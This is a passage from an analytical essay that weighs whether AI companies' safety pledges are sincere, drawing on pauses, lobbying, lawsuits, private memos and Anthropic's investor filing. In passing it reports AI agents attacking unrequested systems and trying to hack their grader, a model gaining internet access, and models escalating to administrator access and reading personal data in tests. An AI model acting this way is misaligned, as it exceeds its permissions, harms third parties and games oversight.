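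Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week pause and new security controls after the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system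 that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

An eleven-day delay matters in a close race, but OpenAI has published no estimate of how much it lost. The company could also have used some of the idle chips to serve customers.

The pause is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives because almost any sensible company would have wanted to stop. After two containment failures in a few months, a third could have brought lawsuits, new laws or the loss of important customers. Altman had also endorsed a slower pace eight days before the September pause began, so carrying on as usual would have been embarrassing. But the second failure sounds minor, and a cynical company might have fixed it quietly without stopping. Anthropic's later delay is better evidence in one respect, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

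### What Amodei proposed, and who agreed

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned swarm would try to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

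Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He did not propose to halt training. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but that democratic countries would lose their lead over China if they slowed down by more than the length of that lead.

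Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Neither said what his own company would do. Altman went further, promising in a post that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as an employee (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

An executive who endorses slowing down if everyone else does gives up little until everyone agrees. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good argument for coordination, because companies are more likely to accept a policy that doesn't put them behind. But it also makes an executive's support for coordination weak evidence of what he would sacrifice.

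The endorsers may also have wanted to avoid harsher regulation. Berkowitz pointed out that Congress was under pressure to act before the November elections, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, and that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. This reason was stronger by the time of Amodei's second essay. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes new rules more likely. A company that expects regulation has a reason to help write it even if it doesn't fear AI.

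Anthropic did more on its own than the other companies. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and moved the start of its next major training run from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also benefited, because it moved staff to security work in the meantime and fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems.

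Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, took the gap as a sign of commercial pressure. The wait costs the company less than it seems to, because researchers can go on using the previous model. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Suppose that the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed (the second figure is invented). The company then loses

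(2.2 − 2.0) × 14 = 2.8 days

of unaided human research. A 90-day wait would cost 18 days. If a new model were a much bigger improvement, even two weeks could be expensive, and that is when a waiting period would matter most for safety.

### The fall in technology shares

The Nasdaq index fell 1% on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The fall could mean that the executives had argued against their own interests, but it could equally mean that investors were worried about the incidents that led to the essay.

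The fall is very weak evidence either way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September. The Nasdaq contains chipmakers, software companies and many other businesses, whose interests can conflict with those of AI labs. If every lab bought fewer chips, for example, Nvidia would lose sales while the labs saved money. A 1% move is also common for a technology index, and share prices respond to interest rates, politics and much else.

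The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay, should be interpreted with similar caution. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was very volatile. It had dipped below its initial price of $83 the week before but recovered to more than $91 before the essay appeared, so investors were already buying for other reasons.

### The argument from regulatory capture

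Sacks and Gurley think a slowdown could benefit the companies asking for it because they are ahead. Suppose a leading company's best model scores 100 and improves by 10 points a month, while a challenger's scores 80 and improves by 14. The challenger will catch up in five months. If the law limits both to 5 points a month, the challenger will stay 20 points behind while the limit lasts.

Compliance costs could hold the challenger back further. A $20 million annual audit program would take 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million. Leading labs might also gain from restrictions on open models, since customers can run such models cheaply on their own computers. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and China seems unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so Olson expects that controls on AI could lead to limits on the use of those models.

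Critics also object to Amodei's suggestion of METR as an evaluator. Sceptics in the industry told Olson about financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, adds that talk of existential risk has served as marketing for Anthropic from the start.

The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on which companies it restrains. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, the leader in the example would slow to 5 points a month while the challenger kept gaining 14, and the gap would close in

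20 ÷ (14 − 5) ≈ 2.2 months.

Anthropic's 14-day wait puts the company at a disadvantage because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Sacks and Gurley are right to worry about a limit that holds everyone back equally, but a rule that held back only the leader would help its rivals catch up, which is the opposite of what they fear.

Some of Amodei's November terms also fit the capture argument badly. A company seeking protection would like one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields anyone who obeys it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every regulation. But Anthropic's own draft bill, leaked a month earlier, would have overridden some state laws. The bills Anthropic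 pays lobbyists to promote are a better basis for judging it than an essay, and those bills may now change. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic, so if they were meant as a bid for favourable rules, the bid has not gone well so far.

### Karpf's version and Alexander's reply

Karpf makes the capture argument without accusing Amodei of lying. He believes Amodei has a conscience but thinks all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company has already adopted the tests it wants governments to require, so its competitors would bear most of the expense of catching up. Anthropic could also revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf would rather see a more aggressive Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies liable for harm, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested.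 He also quotes a critic who says METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw any authority METR has.

This is a strong argument against letting Anthropic design the rules, but a weaker explanation of why Anthropic wants them, since a sincere company might propose the same ones. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, saying that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He needs only the weaker claim that the two will sometimes conflict, and that Anthropic would decide what to do when they did.

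Karpf's most pointed evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". But postponing a sale of shares is probably a poor test of sincerity. Altman, whom Karpf trusts much less, had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, so by this test he is more sincere than Amodei. OpenAI may have preferred not to face public investors while Anthropic was outselling it. Anthropic needed money to stay at the frontier, which its strategy requires, whether or not that strategy is wise.

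Alexander's reply to the cruder versions of the argument is that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience this year gives him some support. According to Z Finance's translation, a director suggested at a meeting that the company advertise the benefits of AI in fields such as drug discovery, as Microsoft and Facebook had once done to improve their images. Amodei refused, saying that this time the issue was closer to human survival. Anthropic later ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. The chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir have all criticized Amodei directly or indirectly, some for excessive pessimism. Telling customers that a product might kill everyone also encourages politicians to ban it, as Sanders wants to do.

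A plan may be real even if it is expensive or foolish, and Anthropic's frightening advertisements did not prevent its record-breaking stock market debut in November. Alexander's point mainly weakens the claim that the companies invented the danger to make money. It hardly affects Karpf's argument, because a company can sincerely fear the danger and still recommend its own product as the protection.

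### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs call the leaders' public support for slower development an illegal agreement among competitors. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, even for a good cause. But the plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement, and three executives endorsing a competitor's essay within nine hours isn't enough to prove one.

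Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A sincere company would want such a waiver so that it could safely talk to its rivals. A company hoping to form a cartel would want one too, so the waiver's terms matter more than the request. A waiver that let companies share test results and security warnings would give them few chances to collude, but one that let them agree on release dates would give them many. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

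The suit makes Sacks's dare look harder to meet than he suggested. Companies that slow down together without the government risk being sued, and companies that ask the government for help risk being accused of regulatory capture. A company can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic has begun to do, but it risks falling behind.

### Which costs could reputation repay?

The table compares these decisions by what each company could have expected at the time.

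| Decision | What the company risked | What it could hope to gain | Could reputation repay the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Early sales, of unknown value | Standing with safety-minded researchers | Probably, as the value looked in 2022 |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract, a wider blacklist, the government's hostility | Loyalty of staff and some customers | Doubtful |
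| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Up to four months of sales and lead | Publicity, less copying, less blame for attacks | Perhaps, together with the other gains |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Eleven days of progress | Fewer dangerous incidents | It hardly needed to, since another incident could have cost more |
| Executives endorse a slowdown | Little until others agree; some legal risk | Influence over new laws | Easily |
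| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks in a close race | Better security, credibility in Washington | Possibly |

The Pentagon refusal is the one decision that a cool-headed executive would probably have expected to lose money. The government had told Anthropic's leaders in advance what it would do, and they could not have counted on a boycott of ChatGPT. The biological filters may also qualify, since they irritate customers every day and win little praise, but outsiders can't tell how much revenue they cost.

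Most of these decisions are Anthropic's, partly because Amodei publicized a list of them. Google or Meta may have cancelled risky products without telling anyone. Anthropic also gains more from each sacrifice than its rivals do, because it recruits and sells on its reputation for safety. The same six-week delay would therefore be better evidence of concern for safety coming from a company with no such reputation to maintain.

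What Anthropic's leaders expected when they refused the Pentagon matters more than how well the company has done since. They may have written down their expectations at the time, in messages to one another, advice to the board or warnings to investors.

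## Private papers, investor filings and lobbying

An executive who had invented a danger to impress the public would have little reason to keep worrying about it in messages to colleagues. One test of a company's sincerity is therefore to compare what it tells the public with what its people tell one another, their investors and the legislators who might regulate them. (The Athenians at Melos also spoke differently behind closed doors than they would have spoken to a crowd.)

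Some differences between what a company tells investors and what it tells senators are innocent, because investors want to know about their money and senators want to know what a bill should contain. A contradiction does count against the company, for example if it warns the public about a danger that its leaders privately dismiss, or calls for strict rules while quietly working for weak ones.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

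The largest set of private papers from an AI company came out through the lawsuit Musk v. OpenAI. Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman and others, and gave it at least $38 million. By 2017, according to Fortune (2026), the founders had realized that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money to build advanced AI. Musk wanted to be chief executive and have majority control. He lost that struggle, left in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The court dismissed the case because Musk had filed too late, and never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

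In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly go on developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is the necessity argument, made in a message not written for the public. But Musk was rich and had been warning people about AI for months, so an email meant to win his money would have looked much the same.

A January 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, is harder to explain as flattery. OpenAI had just told the public that it would share its research widely, but Sutskever told the other founders it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as they came closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied, "Yup." So the founders privately treated openness, which they had presented as a principle, partly as a way to attract staff.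 Sutskever's reason for more secrecy later was safety, and as far as anyone can tell, he was sincere. He feared that someone unscrupulous could use published work to build a dangerous system.

During the fight over control of OpenAI in September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. In the same email, they told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Brockman and Sutskever worked with both men and still couldn't tell what motivated them, so outsiders have reason to be modest about their own judgments.

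The emails are fairly good evidence that the founders believed in the danger, because they worried privately about the same thing they warned of in public, that a single person or company could control very powerful AI. The emails are much weaker evidence that any founder would put that worry ahead of his own position, since each seems to have found it easier to see the risk of someone else being in charge.

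### Brockman's diary

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's private journal, in which he had asked himself in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his OpenAI stake was now worth almost $30 billion. In a deposition quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026), he agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and said that "it definitely mattered".

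Another entry, about a meeting on 6 November 2017, concerns Musk. Brockman wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the nonprofit from him" by turning it into a B corp without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". (By a B corp he meant a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.)

The meaning of Brockman's most damaging entry depends on the word "if", which some reports left out. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie", and that the judge cited his entries when she refused to end the case early. Tokenfeed, a minor AI news site, printed a longer version, in which Brockman wrote that the founders "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit" and went on, "if three months later we're doing a b-corp it is a lie". He was saying that a promise to remain a nonprofit would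 be dishonest if they broke it within months.

That is a worry about lying, and a thoroughly cynical man would be less likely to write it down. But it also shows that Brockman was already considering the change. Six weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk by email that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Altman may have meant it, since the founders hadn't settled anything and OpenAI didn't create a for-profit arm until March 2019, sixteen months after the diary entry and a year after Musk left. The diary fits mixed motives better than either pure fraud or pure commitment to the mission. It contains almost nothing about whether Brockman thought AI was dangerous.

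The case reflects just as poorly on Musk. He owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and he was seeking more than $150 billion. According to The Next Web, he texted Brockman about settling two days before the trial. When Brockman suggested that they drop their claims against individuals, Musk threatened to make him and Altman "the most hated men in America". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reports Max Chafkin's view that both sides were surrendering the moral high ground. The threat doesn't show that Musk's complaint was false, since people with good causes also lose their tempers.

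### How lawsuits choose the quotations

Lawyers look through thousands of pages for the few sentences that will hurt the other side. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest founder writes one sentence in 500 that looks terrible on its own, and a dishonest one writes one in 100. In a diary of 2,000 sentences, the chance that the honest founder has written at least one such sentence is

1 − (499/500)^2000 ≈ 98%.

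Lawyers are practically certain to find something terrible in the dishonest founder's diary, and almost as likely to find it in the honest founder's. The likelihood ratio for that discovery is almost exactly one, so it should change nobody's mind. Counting the terrible sentences would help a great deal, because the honest founder would have written about four and the dishonest one about twenty. But that requires reading the whole diary, and a newspaper reader sees only the worst lines.

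People also use diaries to try out thoughts. Brockman wrote in his diary about what would make him a billionaire, a question many people consider without writing it down. What he did next is better evidence of his motives than the diary entry.

OpenAI was selective too, publishing several of the founders' emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company when he expected to run it. TechYes (2026) notes that the case also exposed texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. No comparable lawsuit has opened the files of Anthropic or Google DeepMind on the same scale. If OpenAI's leaders look more calculating than their rivals, part of the reason is that more of their private messages have been made public.

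### Memos from inside the companies

Some of the harshest private criticism of Altman came from colleagues. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who described memos compiled by OpenAI staff including Sutskever and Amodei. The reporters called the contents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and some board members saw them as evidence about whether Altman should have his job. Sutskever had already confirmed in a deposition for Musk's case that he wrote a 52-page memo to independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

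Both men later founded competitors of OpenAI, but they wrote these memos while they still worked there, so competition is a less likely motive than it would be for a complaint made today. The accusations are about how Altman treated colleagues. If they are true, his public assurances deserve less weight, including those about safety. But the accusations don't show that he privately thinks the danger is small.

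Two of Amodei's messages to Anthropic's staff have leaked. In July 2025 Wired published one explaining why the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although he had often argued that democracies should control AI. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on" and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the capital. In March 2026 The Information published another, in which he wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it cared about "placating employees". Amodei apologized for the second message's tone, which confirmed that it was genuine.

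In both messages he gave staff an argument he also gives the public, either about competition or against military misuse. This is weak evidence against the idea that he says one thing and believes another, because a message to a few thousand employees is nearly a public speech, and a self-deceived leader would have written it too. In the Gulf memo he also set aside a principle when keeping it became expensive, as he more or less said himself.

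In a 2023 memo titled "We Have No Moat", a Google engineer warned that free open models were catching up with both Google and OpenAI. The memo is often quoted in arguments about regulatory capture. Hassabis later confirmed that it was real and said he disagreed with it. So someone at Google was privately worried about the competitors that strict rules might hold back. But the engineer advised working with open-source developers and didn't suggest asking governments to restrain them.

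Meta shows the clearest gap between a public promise and a private rule. In 2023 it joined the White House commitments, which include protecting children, and Wang and colleagues gave it the point for doing so. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called those passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to the document, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Their approval doesn't reveal their motives, but the case shows that an auditor who reads only public documents can award a point to a company whose private instructions contradict its public commitment.

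### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and risks before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. It began trading on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said existed even "within our organization". Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure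 how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Anthropic also presented safety as part of its appeal. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the founders called the company "deeply values-driven". Ortutay adds that it courts business customers by emphasizing safety. Anthropic is open about the fact that its caution is meant to help it sell, so private papers aren't needed to establish this. It remains unclear how the company behaves when caution no longer helps sales.

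A prospectus deserves to be taken more seriously than a speech because of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains a materially false claim or omits something important, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI argues on these grounds that Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk until it had to do so under legal liability.

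The extinction warning in Anthropic's investor filing is weak evidence that the company's leaders believe it. A company can be sued for hiding a risk but hardly ever for exaggerating one, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list anything that might conceivably go wrong. An AI company whose leaders privately dismissed the idea of extinction would probably include the same warning to protect itself. The warning does make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that nobody could have known about the risk.

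The same incentive produces boilerplate. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage about flaws that could pass undetected from one generation of models to the next. The passage ends by warning that Anthropic's ability to deploy "useful AI models could be adversely affected". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that harm to the public appears only as a cost to the company. That is true, but the form requires this framing, so it tells us little about how much Anthropic's leaders care about the public. Alphabet used similar language in its annual report for 2018, warning that ethical problems with AI could hurt its brands.

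Unlike the journalists, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and tried to sound like a normal company. Both impressions can be correct, since a filing of 69,800 words has room for a lot about data centers and staff turnover. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but an investor who reads that AI "could" be catastrophic might reasonably imagine a much lower chance.

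SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing to risk factors, while Anthropic devoted 93 of 335. The comparison is a poor measure of candor because a company's lawyers decide how long the risk section is, and SpaceX also sells rocket launches.

Specific facts that a company would rather not publish are more informative than general warnings. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which suggests that frank warnings carry some legal risk.

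A week after the first filing, Anthropic amended it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found a new statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic probably had to disclose this whatever its motives were, because omitting it just before the sale would have been legally dangerous. Without that risk, a company that wanted to avoid the extra duties attached to the threshold might have kept quiet for longer. The disclosure matters more to the public than the reason for it.

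The filing also supports the view that Anthropic put real business at risk when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and said that customers might delay purchases. By then a district court had found the government's actions retaliatory, while a divided appeals panel had upheld the supply-chain designation. Anthropic wrote the filing eight months after the refusal, so it doesn't record what its leaders expected at the time.

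### Pausing, and the plan to build AI with AI

Anthropic has told the public and investors much the same thing about pausing. In June 2026, shortly after confidentially submitting a draft of its investor filing, the S-1, it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, noted that the company had just raised $65 billion. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's report added that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but thinks that slowing down has to be industry-wide.

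Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced the six-week training delay. On that reading of the filing, Anthropic did slightly more on its own than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had complained that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he was right, the gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told investors is the opposite of what the disguise reading predicts, though a company that tells each audience what it wants to hear would produce the same gap.

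Self-improvement is a more serious matter. Anthropic has warned the public that AI systems which build their successors are a major reason to slow down, and Amodei wants a law limiting how fast this can go. But Mowshowitz reports that the core business plan in the S-1 is to "close the loop", so that AI does the research that improves AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined a statement attacking this combination. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories write that Anthropic warns about such AI "yet races to build it first". (The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor.)

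Anthropic is asking for a limit on what its investors are paying for. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since a driver can campaign for a lower speed limit while keeping up with the traffic, but it will put Anthropic's lobbyists under pressure to ask softly. If they push hard anyway, that would be strong evidence of sincerity.

Anthropic has also made stopping more expensive. Rijo puts its commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, so at that rate the commitments amount to

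895.4 ÷ (4 × 16.956) ≈ 13 years

of revenue. Mills notes that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company that wants people to believe it would pause can tie its hands with a penalty for carrying on. These contracts do roughly the reverse. The computers could still serve customers during a pause in training, so the pause would not waste all of the money, but customers might leave for newer models.

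### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, illustrates the difference this makes with the sale of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things besides the price.

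The law permits that kind of refusal but does little to compel it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the company balances profit against public benefit, so the people who are supposed to benefit can't. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its own success. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

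Many critics expect shareholder pressure to test Anthropic's safety commitments. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, predicts that the company will be beholden to shareholders "first and foremost", and McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports similar doubts. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single share with no right to profits, so new shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. Shareholders can still exert pressure through the stock price, because staff own shares and the company will need more capital.

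The structure gives the public less protection if the founders themselves change. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will gain control only once enough founders have left. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by Tangermann, says you either trust the founders and trustees to strike the balance "or you don't", which isn't very comforting for anyone worried about self-deception.

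### Where the companies stood on actual bills

Altman told Musk in 2015 that their laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. The next month Time magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to European officials, in September 2022, that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties in the draft AI Act. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views, and that the law and the technology had changed since. The dates make its positions somewhat easier to reconcile, because OpenAI wrote the paper before ChatGPT came out, and someone could sincerely think GPT-3 harmless and its successors dangerous.

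California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it would have bound the companies soon. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them if they didn't. The table lists positions on the bill and in two later disputes, one over the European code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act and the other over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

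| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) | Overriding state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Asked for a single national approach |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Lobbied for the ban, according to the Financial Times |

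OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that SB 1047 might drive engineers out of California. Google thought parts of the bill were technically unworkable and that it would punish responsible developers. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, and later refused to sign the European code because it thought the code created legal uncertainty. Anthropic first wanted to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk also supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

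A sincere company can oppose a badly written bill, and several independent researchers disliked this one. OpenAI's preference for federal law would be more convincing if the company had then worked for a federal law of similar strength. Instead, in March 2025, it proposed giving companies relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This would have replaced mandatory state rules with optional national ones, which is roughly what a strategic company would want.

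Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban that summer, and Amodei called it too blunt an instrument. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, explaining that it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Endorsing SB 53 was a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than supporting SB 1047 might have been, because SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework Anthropic already had. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met European or federal standards. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

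In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that New York's RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations. In December, after Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes that softened the bill and brought it closer to California's law, both Anthropic and OpenAI praised it and repeated that they wanted a national standard. If a company praises a law only after its lobbyists or their allies have weakened it, the praise is poor evidence that the company wants to be regulated.

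### Following the money

American companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took or what wording they asked for. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000 on lobbying across all subjects, from taxes to AI. These figures indicate how much access each company had, but not whether it used that access to strengthen rules or weaken them.

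Political donations are more revealing because the committees that receive them have known aims. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main early backers of Leading the Future, a committee that supports lighter AI rules. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, not for OpenAI, but his support for the committee is awkward for a company that says it welcomes regulation. The committee says that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and help China. Meta has set up its own committees and gives much the same reason.

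Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First in support of AI regulation. The gift fits the company's public position, but also an interest in rules it could easily meet. It made enemies of well-funded people, though, and a company that wanted only to avoid political conflict in Washington would not have made it.

### The leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026, while the company was still sharing it confidentially with Congress. The draft is the best evidence so far of what an AI company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to read it. Outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

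A month earlier, Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year. Someone who believed that would presumably want the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent, especially since an AI system can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. The private request was softer than the public warning, as the disguise reading predicts.

Anthropic says it was drafting a bill that could pass. It called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The president opposed what he called robust regulation, and many legislators agreed with him, so a sincere lobbyist might well have started with a modest bill. But compromise is a weaker explanation for the override of state laws, which was in Anthropic's own first draft. No one has shown that a hostile senator forced the company to include it, and it had opposed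 the ten-year ban on such laws only the year before. Anthropic could reply that a ban with nothing in its place is worse than a national standard that replaces weaker state rules, which is a fair distinction if the standard is strong.

In November, after the criticism, Amodei said that states should stay free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have learned what the public would accept. The next draft its lobbyists give Congress will help show which, especially if that draft, like the earlier one, was never meant to be published.

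## Testimony from insiders, former staff and independent experts

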